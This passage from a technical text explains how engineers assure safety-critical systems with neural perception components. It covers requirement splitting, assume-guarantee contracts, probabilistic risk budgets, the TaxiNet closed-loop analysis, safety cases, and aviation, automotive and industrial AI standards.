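| Original requirement | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C and A; B and B; D and QM |
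| ASIL C | B and A; C and QM |
| ASIL B | A and A; B and QM |

QM stands for ordinary quality management, with no safety-specific demands. Each element must be able to fulfil the original requirement by itself. Engineers must show that the two elements are sufficiently independent, and must still integrate and verify the pair at the original level. The levels describe how rigorous the development must be, so using two B elements to meet a D requirement is not a matter of multiplying their failure rates.

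Engineers could try to meet an ASIL D requirement for detecting pedestrians with two learned detectors at level B. They would have to bring each detector to B, which is already difficult without a specification or readable design, and then justify treating the two as independent. In a conventional pair, they look for shared power supplies, clocks, software libraries and suppliers, and can often separate them. Two networks can also share training data and labels, which engineers can separate with extra effort. But a crouching person in poor light would still be harder to detect than someone standing in the open, and by Eckhardt and Lee's result, that difference alone is enough to make failures coincide. The standard requires sufficient rather than perfect independence, so engineers could argue from a measured overlap in failures. The independence claim, which was supposed to reduce the burden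 on each detector, would then depend on test data.

The split into D and QM avoids most of this. The conventional element has to meet the whole requirement, and the learned one adds performance. The cart's scanner, stopping program and brakes would have to meet the requirement for objects straight ahead. Engineers would still have to show that the camera network is isolated from them, so that it can't interfere. But the network could miss every person the scanner misses without weakening the safety argument, because the argument doesn't depend on multiplying their error rates.

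## Contracts between components, and the verification theory still missing

The conventional half of the warehouse cart consists of a scanner, a short program and a set of brakes. Different companies may build them, and nobody wants to verify all three again whenever one changes. Engineers therefore write a contract for each part that states what the part assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. If each part's guarantee satisfies the next part's assumptions, engineers can verify the parts separately and still draw a conclusion about the cart. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning.

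### The basic rule

Let $\langle A \rangle\, M\, \langle G \rangle$ mean that component $M$ guarantees $G$ in any surroundings that satisfy $A$. The simplest rule for two components is

$$\frac{\langle A \rangle\, M_1\, \langle B \rangle \qquad \langle B \rangle\, M_2\, \langle G \rangle}{\langle A \rangle\, M_1 \parallel M_2\, \langle G \rangle}$$

The two claims above the line justify the one below it, where $M_1 \parallel M_2$ is the system with both components running together.

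For the cart, $M_1$ is the scanner. Its contract assumes a clean lens and solid, opaque objects, and guarantees a reading every 0.1 seconds that never exceeds the true distance by more than 0.1 metres. $M_2$ is the program together with the brakes. The cart needs 1.4 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, the reading may be 0.1 metres too high, and the cart travels 0.2 metres between readings. These distances add up to 1.7 metres, so if the program brakes at any reading of 1.7 metres or less, the cart stops before it reaches a stationary object. An engineer can prove this using the scanner's contract, without knowing how the scanner works.

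The program also assumes the brakes deliver 2 metres per second squared of deceleration. The scanner can't guarantee that, so it becomes an assumption of the whole cart, part of $A$. Ariane 5 was lost because its reused software assumed a limit on horizontal bias that no other part of the rocket guaranteed.

Contracts also make parts replaceable. A new scanner can replace the old one if its contract adds no assumptions and keeps every guarantee. A scanner with an error of 5 centimetres qualifies. A scanner that works only in dim light can't be substituted, even if it is accurate to a centimetre, because its contract adds an assumption about lighting.

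Parts often depend on each other. The scanner may be accurate only up to 2 metres per second, a limit that the program enforces using the scanner's readings. Reasoning in a circle about such parts can fail. If two lamps are each required to show green whenever the other does, both can stay red forever without breaking either contract. Engineers avoid this problem by reasoning in steps. The cart starts at rest, the accuracy of each reading depends only on the speed up to that moment, and each speed command depends only on readings already taken. By induction, both guarantees hold at every step.

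### A camera network in place of the scanner

If a camera network supplies the distance, its makers can report that it was accurate to within 0.1 metres on 99.9 percent of the test images, but $M_2$ requires every reading to be that accurate. Engineers could weaken the conclusion to a bound on the probability of a collision, because the cart can hit something only if the network violates its guarantee or some other assumption fails. They would then need the probability that the network violates its guarantee in operation.

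That probability depends on the other components, because they determine which images the network receives. For example, Boeing's experimental TaxiNet network estimates a taxiing aircraft's position from camera images. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) divided the taxiway into five bands and counted how often the network reported the right one. It was right for 62 percent of all images, but for 84 percent of those taken near the centreline and only 25 percent of those taken near the left edge. An error can make the controller steer the aircraft away from the centreline, into areas where the network makes more errors. A single error rate measured on a fixed set of images is therefore a poor guide to how often the network will be wrong over a whole journey.

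A written contract is still useful for a learned part. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) want it to specify units, coordinate systems, the conditions under which a prediction should be reliable, and how the part signals that it can't make a reliable prediction. They point out that the contract documents what engineers expect of the part but doesn't guarantee it.

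### A risk budget for one hour

Once guarantees are probabilities, engineers have to divide the permitted risk among parts and moments. If the network makes ten decisions a second, it makes 36,000 in an hour. By the union bound, the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities:

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) \le \sum_{i=1}^{36{,}000} p_i.$$

If the hourly target is $10^{-9}$ and every decision gets an equal share, each may fail with a probability of at most

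$$\frac{10^{-9}}{36{,}000} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-14}.$$

To support that figure, testers would need the same 3 billion failure-free hours as for the hourly target. Designers can still use the budget to trade risk between parts, for instance by giving the brakes a smaller share and the network a larger one.

The union bound holds however the failures are related, and it is nearly exact for rare failures that are independent. With $n$ independent decisions that each fail with probability $p$, the exact probability of at least one failure is $1-(1-p)^n$, which is smaller than the bound $np$ by about $(np)^2/2$. When $np$ is $10^{-9}$, the difference is about $5 \times 10^{-19}$.

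The bound is too pessimistic when failures cluster. If failures always come in runs of 50 successive images, there are 50 times fewer separate occasions for failure, and the share per image rises to $1.4 \times 10^{-12}$. If one cause spoils either every image in the hour or none, the share rises to $10^{-9}$.

It is also too pessimistic when the system can recover from an error. Suppose designers let the cart brake at 2.5 metres instead of 1.7. The extra 0.8 metres allow for four missed readings in a row, so only a run of five is dangerous. If misses are independent and each has probability $p$, the hourly target requires

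$$36{,}000 \times p^5 \le 10^{-9}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \le 0.0019.$$

By this calculation, a network that misses one image in 500, which sounds achievable, would be reliable enough for an airliner, but only if its misses are independent. At that rate, the network misses about 70 images an hour. If just one miss in a thousand persists for five images, because the person ahead is wearing a dark coat, the cart has a dangerous run of misses about every 14 hours.

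In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues use contracts of this form for control programs that sometimes miss their deadlines. One kind allows at most $m$ misses in a row, and another requires at least $m$ of every $k$ runs to finish on time. They then calculate how far a given pattern of misses can push the system from its ideal path. For a neural network that processes camera images, it also seems better to ask how far a given pattern of errors can push the system off its path than whether the network is accurate enough in general. However, engineers can usually only estimate that pattern.

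### Replacing a network with a table of its errors

Păsăreanu and colleagues (2023) analyse the whole loop of camera, network, controller and aircraft without looking inside the network. The network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels.

1. They divide the aircraft's position into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide, and its heading into left, straight and right. This gives 15 states.
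2. They run the network on 11,108 labelled images and count its answers for each true position and heading. When the heading was straight, it reported straight for 4,748 images, left for 2,139 and right for 148. The estimated probabilities are therefore 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021.
3. They replace the camera and the network with this table. Whenever the modelled aircraft is heading straight, a random draw with those three probabilities determines what the controller receives.
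4. They add the controller, which goes straight or turns left or right, and a simple rule for how the aircraft moves. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one.
5. A program called PRISM calculates the probability that the aircraft gets more than 8 metres from the centreline, or turns more than 35 degrees from it, within a chosen number of steps.

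The size of the table depends on the number of states, not the size of the network, so the method could handle a network with billions of parameters. A calculation over 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. The table also partly accounts for the feedback between controller and network, because it has a separate row for each position and heading. When an error moves the aircraft off the centreline, the model uses the worse error probabilities that apply there.

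A hand calculation from the published probabilities gives an aircraft that starts on the centreline, pointing straight, a 0.9 percent chance of leaving the taxiway within three steps and a 1.7 percent chance of turning too far. Păsăreanu and colleagues also modelled a run-time check on the network's internal values, which rejects 18 percent of images and has the camera try again. If the camera always gets an acceptable image eventually, the two probabilities fall to about 0.4 and 0.8 percent. These are poor figures for an aircraft, but the system is experimental and the model coarse. The analysis is useful because it lets engineers calculate how a better network, or a check on a bad one, affects the safety of the whole loop.

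Several assumptions behind the calculation are questionable. In 398 images taken near the left edge, the network never placed the aircraft right of the centreline, so the model gives that mistake a probability of zero. With 398 trials, the true probability could be as high as 0.75 percent. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to allow for sampling error, but left out mistakes that never occurred in the data. They also could not extend the calculation beyond three moves of the aircraft within two hours.

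The model's most questionable assumption is that, for a given aircraft state, the network's errors are independent from one step to the next. On a real taxiway, successive images have the same light, wet patches and worn paint, so a single cause can produce several errors in a row. The network misreads a straight heading as a left one 30 percent of the time. Three such errors in a row would have a probability of about 3 percent if they were independent, but 30 percent if whatever caused the first also caused the next two.

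### Bright and dark taxiways

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) removed part of this assumption. They split the images into bright and dark sets and made a table for each. The network got the heading right on 91 percent of the bright images but only 54 percent of the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability of an error over 40 steps, assuming at least a 90 percent probability that the aircraft starts on the centreline and pointing straight.

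| Light during the 40 steps | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Drawn again at every step, as in a single pooled table | 0.307 |

The accuracy figures imply that about 43 percent of the images are bright. If 43 percent of journeys were entirely bright and the rest entirely dark, the average would be about 0.33, so the pooled table gives a reasonable average. But the pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright journey and not much more than half the right figure for a dark one. An operator who saw only the pooled figure would not know to stop using the system at dusk. Watson and colleagues advise against taking the absolute numbers too literally because the models are so abstract, but the difference between light and dark is large enough to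 be credible despite this.

They also give a version of the assume-guarantee rule with probabilities. Its basic statement is

$$\{\phi\}\; C\; \{\psi\}\; \{\epsilon\},$$

where $C$ is a period of operation, such as 20 steps in bright light. If the probabilities of the possible starting states satisfy condition $\phi$, then $C$ ends in an error with probability at most $\epsilon$. If no error occurs, the probabilities of the states at the end satisfy $\psi$. When a second period has a bound $\epsilon'$ and its starting condition follows from $\psi$, the probability of an error over both is at most

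$$1 - (1-\epsilon)(1-\epsilon').$$

If the same condition holds at the start and end of every kind of period, engineers can chain any number of periods in any order. For a model racing car guided by lidar, the bound on straight track is zero for any number of segments. For the aircraft in unpredictable light, the bound is 0.306 for one period and grows to 0.84 after five. The rule never gives a bound that is too low, but it can give one that is far too high. The analysis still assumes that errors at different steps within a period are independent, so it does not cover a patch of glare that lasts for ten images.

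### What a better theory would have to supply

Engineers still need a way to specify what perception has to achieve. One promising approach is to start with a requirement on the whole system and work back to the network. In the TaxiNet model, nearly all of the 1.7 percent chance of turning too far comes from the network reporting left for 10.7 percent of images in which the aircraft points right. To bring the chance down to 0.1 percent, engineers would have to cut that error rate to roughly 0.6 percent, while many other error rates could stay as they are. Testers can check this requirement, and it follows from the limit on the whole system. Checking it still relies on people to label the true heading, which is easy with a surveyed taxiway but much harder when the label is "person about to cross".

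They also need models of the environment whose error they know. If every row of a Markov chain is within $e$ of the real probabilities, in the sense that no event at that step is off by more than $e$, then after $N$ steps

$$|P_{\text{model}} - P_{\text{real}}| \le N e.$$

With an error of 2 percentage points per step, a probability calculated over 40 steps could be off by 80 points. To support a target of $10^{-9}$ over 36,000 steps, the model would have to be accurate to $2.8 \times 10^{-14}$ at each step. This bound is often pessimistic, especially for loops that correct their own errors, but nobody can measure a street anywhere near that accurately. The alternative is to replace uncertain probabilities with the worst case. Taken too far, this makes every system look unsafe, because other drivers could steer into the car whatever it does. A usable model therefore has to mix measured probabilities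 with worst-case assumptions, and someone has to justify where each is used.

Engineers need guarantees that weaken gradually under distribution shift instead of disappearing. One simple guarantee covers a limited kind of shift, in which no input becomes more than $r$ times as common as it was in testing. The network's error rate then grows by a factor of at most $r$. For example, if stocktaking triples the share of crouching people and changes nothing else, the error rate can at most triple. No finite $r$ covers an object that never appeared in testing, so the guarantee does not apply to the inputs that engineers worry about most. Watson and colleagues handle a switch between two known kinds of light and leave gradual changes to future work.

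Dependent errors are difficult for a related reason. Bensalem and colleagues distinguish statements about a perception network's average error over all inputs from statements about its error on the current input. The average is good enough if the network's failures are unrelated to those of other components. If failures occur together, engineers need the statement about the current input, which is more accurate but requires evidence about each individual image. That evidence is much harder to get than an average.

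The last gap is re-verification after retraining. Under the replacement rule, engineers need not verify the whole cart again if the new network meets the old one's contract. With the table method, they could run the new version on the stored images, count its errors and repeat the calculation within minutes. But the stored images become less reliable as a test with each use. If the operator tries several versions every month and installs whichever does best on the same images, the results gradually become too favourable, and only newly labelled images can correct this. Engineers would save more work if they could show that retraining had changed the network's answers only in certain situations, because the old evidence would still apply elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues list such partial re-assurance among the open problems.

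### Four research agendas

Researchers disagree about which of these gaps to close first and what kind of guarantee to aim for. The verified-AI agenda comes from formal methods, the field that proves properties of hardware and software. It aims for strong, ideally provable assurance that a system meets mathematical requirements. This requires a model of the system, a model of the environment and a property to prove, and the agenda describes all three as hard to write for a learned part. It also proposes having a program work out the weakest assumptions about the environment under which the system is safe, in a form that sensors can check during operation. For the cart, such an assumption might be that nobody steps out from a corner less than 1.4 metres ahead. If the assumption fails, the cart can at least detect this and respond.

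Bensalem and colleagues think that existing work cannot achieve provable guarantees for safety-critical systems with learned parts. They consider a guarantee that failures never happen infeasible in practice, because the environment is too uncertain, and aim for a statistical one:

$$P(\text{error} \le \epsilon) > 1 - \delta.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, engineers would be 95 percent confident that the error rate is at most one in 1,000. To reach that confidence, Bensalem and colleagues add a monitor alongside the network. It groups past inputs by the network's internal representation of them, draws a box around each group, and marks the box good or bad according to whether the network was right. The monitor accepts a new input that falls in a good box and rejects one that falls in a bad box.

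Each box has its own bound, and another bound covers how often new inputs fall inside any of the boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two kinds of bound to future work, and it will take a lot of data. With one box, about 3,000 correct examples support the figures above. To be 95 percent confident about 1,000 boxes at once, engineers need about 9,900 examples in each, or nearly 10 million in total. The examples must also come from the conditions of use.

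Guaranteed Safe AI, a more ambitious proposal from 2024, requires a world model (a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect the world), a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency built its Safeguarded AI programme on the same three parts. The obvious objection is that, while engineers can write good equations for a cart or part of a power grid, the world model for a system that gives medical advice would have to predict what patients do with the advice. Supporters can answer that the model need not be exact if it includes everything that might happen, but a model that includes enough human behaviour to be safe may leave no action that the verifier can approve.

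Zheng and colleagues propose a more cautious agenda in 2026. Neural networks would turn sensor data into an explicit description of objects and their relations, and conventional programs would reason about that description. Large general-purpose models could draft specifications, tests and proofs, but independent checkers would decide which drafts to accept. During operation, a verified controller would be on standby to take over. Research would begin with tasks where a program can check the answer, then move to whole systems, and only much later to the large models themselves. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this design still fails if the network leaves a pedestrian out of the description.

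| Agenda | Guarantee it aims for | What the safety argument would rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Verified AI | Proof where possible, with probabilities where data support them | Models of the system and environment, and assumptions checked in operation |
| Bensalem and colleagues | A bound on the error rate, with a stated confidence | A monitor built from past data, and representative samples |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | Proof relative to a world model | The world model, the specification and the proof checker |
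| Zheng and colleagues | Proof for some parts, test evidence for others | Explicit interfaces and a verified fallback controller |

Two of these differences seem hard to reconcile. Bensalem and colleagues want guarantees about parts to add up to one statistical statement about the system. Zheng and colleagues argue that a proof, a simulation result and a record of interventions are different in kind, and that nobody should combine them into a single confidence score. A single number doesn't show which assumption it depends on, just as the pooled TaxiNet figure didn't show the effect of the light. But without one, a designer can't tell whether the evidence meets a target of $10^{-9}$.

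They also differ in how much of the world must be modelled. Guaranteed Safe AI needs a model broad enough to cover the consequences of whatever the AI system does, while Zheng and colleagues try to restrict proof to interfaces and physical limits. The narrower approach looks more realistic for machines such as the cart, because a speed limit or a stopping distance holds whatever the network proposes. It is less useful for systems whose harmful actions nobody can list, which Guaranteed Safe AI is partly meant to address.

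Engineers can already verify small controllers against a model, so the claim that existing work cannot provide guarantees is too strong in that case. They still lack a way to extend these results across an interface between a component with a proof and one with only a previously measured error rate.

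## The safety case, and what regulators accept

Engineers have no general method for calculating what a proof about the brakes and a test of the camera's neural network establish together, so they combine the two by argument. A safety case sets out that argument for someone else to check. Its writers start with a claim about the whole system and divide it into smaller claims, explaining at each division why the smaller claims are enough. They support the smallest claims with evidence such as a proof, a test report or a design review. A good safety case also records doubts, including those its writers could not resolve.

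### A safety case for a guarded car

Take a car with a learned detector for vehicles and people, and a verified guard that brakes for solid objects its lidar finds ahead. Bansal and colleagues calculated that such a guard can protect a car from hitting a stationary saloon at up to about 17 metres per second. The top claim might be that the car, driving itself by day in clear air on dry city streets, has collisions no more often than a stated target allows. It would rest on claims like these:

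| Claim | Support | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops before any stationary vehicle ahead | Proof of the braking program, geometry of the lidar beams, brake measurements | Very dark or mirrored surfaces may return no signal |
| The network can reach the brakes only through the guard | Hypervisor configuration, attempts to break out | Someone may add a connection later |
| The car stops driving itself when fog sets in | Conventional fog sensor, rules in ordinary code | Fog may start just beyond the sensor's range |
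| The detector reports people walking into the car's path in time | **Tests alone** | People in service may differ from those in the tests |
| The hazard list is complete enough | Hazard analysis, independent review | Reviewers may share the designers' blind spots |

The guard's guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so people crossing the road depend on the learned detector. Suppose someone walks into the car's path once every ten hours, and the target allows one such collision in ten million hours. If every miss causes a collision, the detector can miss at most one person in a million. To show this, testers would need about 3 million encounters without a miss. A thousand cars, each driving ten hours a day, would take more than eight years to collect that many.

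The top claim can't be stronger than this one, however good the other evidence is. Engineers who write the safety case early can still change the design, for example by making the car slow down wherever people walk close to the lane.

Doubts also add up. If the engineers are 99 percent confident in each of the five claims, and the top claim follows from them, they can count on only 95 percent confidence in the top claim.

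### Assurance 2.0, AMLAS and UL 4600

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 is a stricter way to write such arguments. As far as possible, every step should be deductive, so that the larger claim must be true if the smaller claims are. An engineer who argues from "the detector passed its tests" to "the detector is reliable on the road" therefore has to state and support the claim that the test encounters resemble those on the road.

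They also ask how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the claim is that a detector misses one person in 10,000, and the worry is that it misses one in 1,000. The better detector would get through 100 encounters without a miss 99 percent of the time and the worse one 90 percent of the time, so passing this test hardly supports the claim. With 3,000 encounters the figures are 74 and 5 percent, so passing is about 15 times as probable for the better detector.

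Bloomfield and Rushby call a recorded doubt a defeater. The team must refute it, change the design or argument, or keep it in the safety case as a residual risk that the people responsible have accepted. Tan (2026) notes in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that Bloomfield and Rushby want the architecture to compensate for components that engineers can assure only weakly. A strongly assured guard or a second component of a different kind could do this.

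AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, covers only the learned component. It has six stages: setting the scope, deriving safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage has a template argument for engineers to complete. The developers of SMIRK, the pedestrian emergency brake with explicit data requirements, followed this method. AMLAS helps reviewers find gaps in the evidence, but for a perception network that evidence is still mostly test results.

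UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020 for autonomous vehicles and other products, covers the safety case for the whole product. Much of it consists of prompts, which are hazards and common mistakes that the safety case must either address or give a reason for leaving out. The standard requires an independent assessment but does not prescribe a technology or an acceptable accident rate.

It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. For the guarded car, the maker could count how often the lidar finds a person the learned detector missed. If this happens more often than the claim about the detector allows, the maker has to respond, even if the guard stopped the car every time.

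### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who wrote the case had missed the fire hazard and treated the work largely as paperwork. They had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

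Nancy Leveson, who had tested N-version programming with Knight, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite this kind of confirmation bias. People whose task is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, so she wanted them to look for ways it could be unsafe. She also pointed out how little evidence there was that safety cases make systems safer. Confirmation bias seems an especially serious problem for learned components, because a developer can nearly always find another test set on which a network does well.

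Defeaters and independent assessors are partial remedies, since both make someone look for faults. Engineers can also set the pass criteria before they see the results. Tan did this for a structural analysis of part of a wing spar, divided into 17 units of work. The calculated stresses were low enough to pass, but the evidence that the calculation was accurate enough did not meet the criteria set beforehand, so the stress criteria went to an engineer for judgement instead of passing automatically. This is a single case, run by the method's author, but it shows how a rule can stop engineers from accepting a favourable result without adequate evidence of its accuracy.

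One weakness of sending doubtful results to a person is that people rely too much on automation. Tan cites research that found this in both novices and experts, and found that training alone does not prevent it. Reviewers also can't record doubts that don't occur to them. In-service indicators are useful partly because they can show that a claim is false even if nobody foresaw the reason.

### Learning assurance in aviation

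Aviation regulators normally expect developers to trace flight software from requirements to code. For learned components, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed "learning assurance", which focuses instead on the data, the training and their verification (Aviation Today, 2021). The applicant has to show that a model trained on a sample will perform adequately on data it hasn't seen.

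The process is shaped like a W, or two Vs side by side. Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* describes it in detail. In the first V, engineers write requirements for the model, describe the conditions it must handle, collect data that cover them, then train and verify the model on development computers. The chosen model becomes the design specification for the second V, in which engineers implement it on the aircraft's hardware. They repeat the earlier tests there and add others for running time and memory.

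Conventional traceability therefore still works in the second V, because engineers can check that the program on the aircraft computes what the trained model computes. The missing link is between the requirements and the model. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's latest concept paper, the agency treats the operating domain as a "proxy" for that link. The applicant shows that an output was produced under conditions the system was designed to handle, instead of tracing it to a requirement. This is weaker than tracing, because a network can be wrong in the middle of its operating domain.

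EASA therefore asks for more evidence about the model. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) lists numerical bounds on generalisation, verification against requirements, and evidence of stable behaviour across the operating domain, including rare cases. However, EASA sets objectives without saying which methods meet them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises this and finds little guidance on how to derive a network's operating conditions from those of the whole system. The main challenges Cofer identifies in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* include checking dataset quality and showing that a model has no unintended behaviour.

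In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications that respond to the EU's AI Act. They cover systems that assist people and systems that act under human oversight. EASA told the training publisher Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that it would initially limit how critical such systems can be. It would also bar safety-related systems from learning in service. Developers could still retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change.

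The proposal is not yet law. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not answered the comments by 10 September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that it was due in 2026.

The June 2026 concept paper isn't binding either, and EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge) and advanced automation, where the responsible person may be remote or absent.

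Pilots' representatives want stricter limits. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses and that people must keep all decision-making authority. Read literally, this position would exclude most perception networks. EASA instead distinguishes the explanation a pilot needs in flight from the one an engineer or accident investigator needs later, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*.

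### Whether a guard earns credit

In a September 2026 paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) asks for evidence about data, robustness, human oversight and monitoring in service, but does not make independent monitors a general requirement. Grosvenor and colleagues read the aviation guidance as placing learned components behind such monitors, which seems too strong.

A guard can still help under the older system-level rules, which let designers develop the function it checks to a lower assurance level, though not below level C if the function was originally assigned level A. Christensen and colleagues report that developers have used conventional assurance for some learned components up to level C, including one that recognises runway signs. Standard verification methods are not sufficient above that level.

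According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the concept paper also proposes that EASA could lower an AI system's required assurance level by one if the applicant shows that the system makes operations safer overall. Adding a guard would not be enough without that demonstrated benefit, and the reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions.

EASA is less strict about AI tools that approved organisations use in their work. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. An in-flight guard rarely meets this condition, because it checks whether a command is safe, not whether all the network's outputs are correct.

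Christensen and colleagues describe an exception, which again pairs a collision-avoidance network with a small lookup table for the inputs the network gets wrong. In their best designs, the network reproduces at least 97 percent of the original table, and for horizontal manoeuvres the pair takes up almost a thousand times less space than that table. The original table is the complete specification, so engineers can check the pair against every entry, which gives stronger evidence than testing a sample.

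The guarantee covers only the points in the table, and an aircraft in flight is usually between those points. Engineers also have to justify how the system chooses an entry. The systems are simplified, open-source versions, and the full tables could be up to 10,000 times larger. The method also needs a complete specification to compare with, which nobody has for a pedestrian detector.

### The FAA, the joint standard and an unconfirmed approval

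The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which continues to change. It recommends starting with lower-risk uses and relying on industry standards where possible. Because it is a plan rather than a certification method, it doesn't settle which evidence can replace traceability. Grosvenor and colleagues describe an AI airspace management system that the FAA itself introduced in September 2026, under which controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

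The standards bodies SAE, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, are jointly writing a process standard, ARP6983/ED-324. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls it the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. EUROCAE held a public consultation on a draft until mid-September 2025, as its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced. Tan still described the standard as a draft in October 2026. Once it is published, regulators will have to decide whether to accept it as a way of meeting their rules.

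An approved product would show applicants more clearly what evidence is enough. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the agency might certify an AI-based traffic detection system early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment in service. It is unconfirmed whether EASA has approved the system and, if so, on what evidence. The agency's September paper mentions no such approval, but it deals with policy rather than individual products.

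### Standards for cars and industrial machines

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts the safety standards for road vehicles to AI. Engineers derive safety requirements for the AI system and its data, verify them, monitor the system in use, and combine the evidence in an assurance argument. The document supplements ISO 26262, so carmakers can still split a strict requirement between a conventional element and a learned one if the two are sufficiently independent.

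ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) gives guidance for safety functions in any industry and sorts AI technologies into three classes. Engineers can develop class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology doesn't fully meet those standards, but engineers can identify the properties it needs and methods for achieving them. For class III, nobody knows of sufficient methods.

TR 5469 also grades how AI is used. At the lowest level, D, the AI plays no part in the safety function and can't affect it, because engineers have separated the two and constrained the AI's behaviour. The warehouse cart's camera network could qualify if the scanner, the stopping program and the brakes met the whole safety requirement on their own. TR 5469 contains only guidance, but its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set requirements.

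| Document | Standing | What replaces traceability | Whether a guard lowers the demand on the learned part |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposal and concept paper | Not yet binding | Evidence about the data, the learning and the operating domain | Yes, within limits, under existing system-level rules |
| FAA roadmap | Plan | Left to later guidance | Same existing rules |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | A documented learning process with its own verification | Same existing rules |
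| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published | Requirements for the AI system and its data, and an assurance argument | Yes, by splitting requirements under ISO 26262 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published guidance | Required properties and methods for achieving them | Yes, greatly if the part can't affect the safety function |

### Approval before use, or recall afterwards

A regulator must approve the design of a new type of airliner before an airline can put it into service. American carmakers declare that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate defects and order recalls after sale. Those standards mostly cover conventional equipment, so a carmaker can meet all of them without showing how often its pedestrian detector fails. The European Union approves types of car before sale, and its 2022 rules for fully automated driving systems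 include assessing the maker's safety concept and auditing its safety management.

Recalls work best for faults that appear often and do limited damage. In December 2023, two driverless Waymo taxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck minutes apart as it was being towed at an odd angle. Every car had the same fault, so the second crash happened before anyone could act on the first. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo corrected its software and recalled 444 vehicles, so the correction could reach every car.

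The thousand cars from the earlier example together drive 10,000 hours a day. If a fault causes a crash once in 100,000 hours, the first crash can be expected after about ten days. If it causes one in ten million hours, the first can be expected after nearly three years. A thousand airliners flying ten hours a day would accumulate hours at the same rate, but the first crash could kill hundreds of people. Aviation therefore has good reason to require approval before service, even though testing by then can't demonstrate a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour.

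Requiring approval before use makes frequent retraining difficult if every new version needs another review. The US Food and Drug Administration partly solves this for medical devices by letting a manufacturer submit a plan that describes the intended changes to a learned component, how the manufacturer will test them and what results they must achieve. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

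For the warehouse cart, such a plan could cover the monthly retraining. It might require fresh labelled data and 3,000 hours without a takeover by the guard before a new version enters normal service. It would not cover a new camera or a move to another building, because either could invalidate the evidence the regulator relied on to approve the plan.
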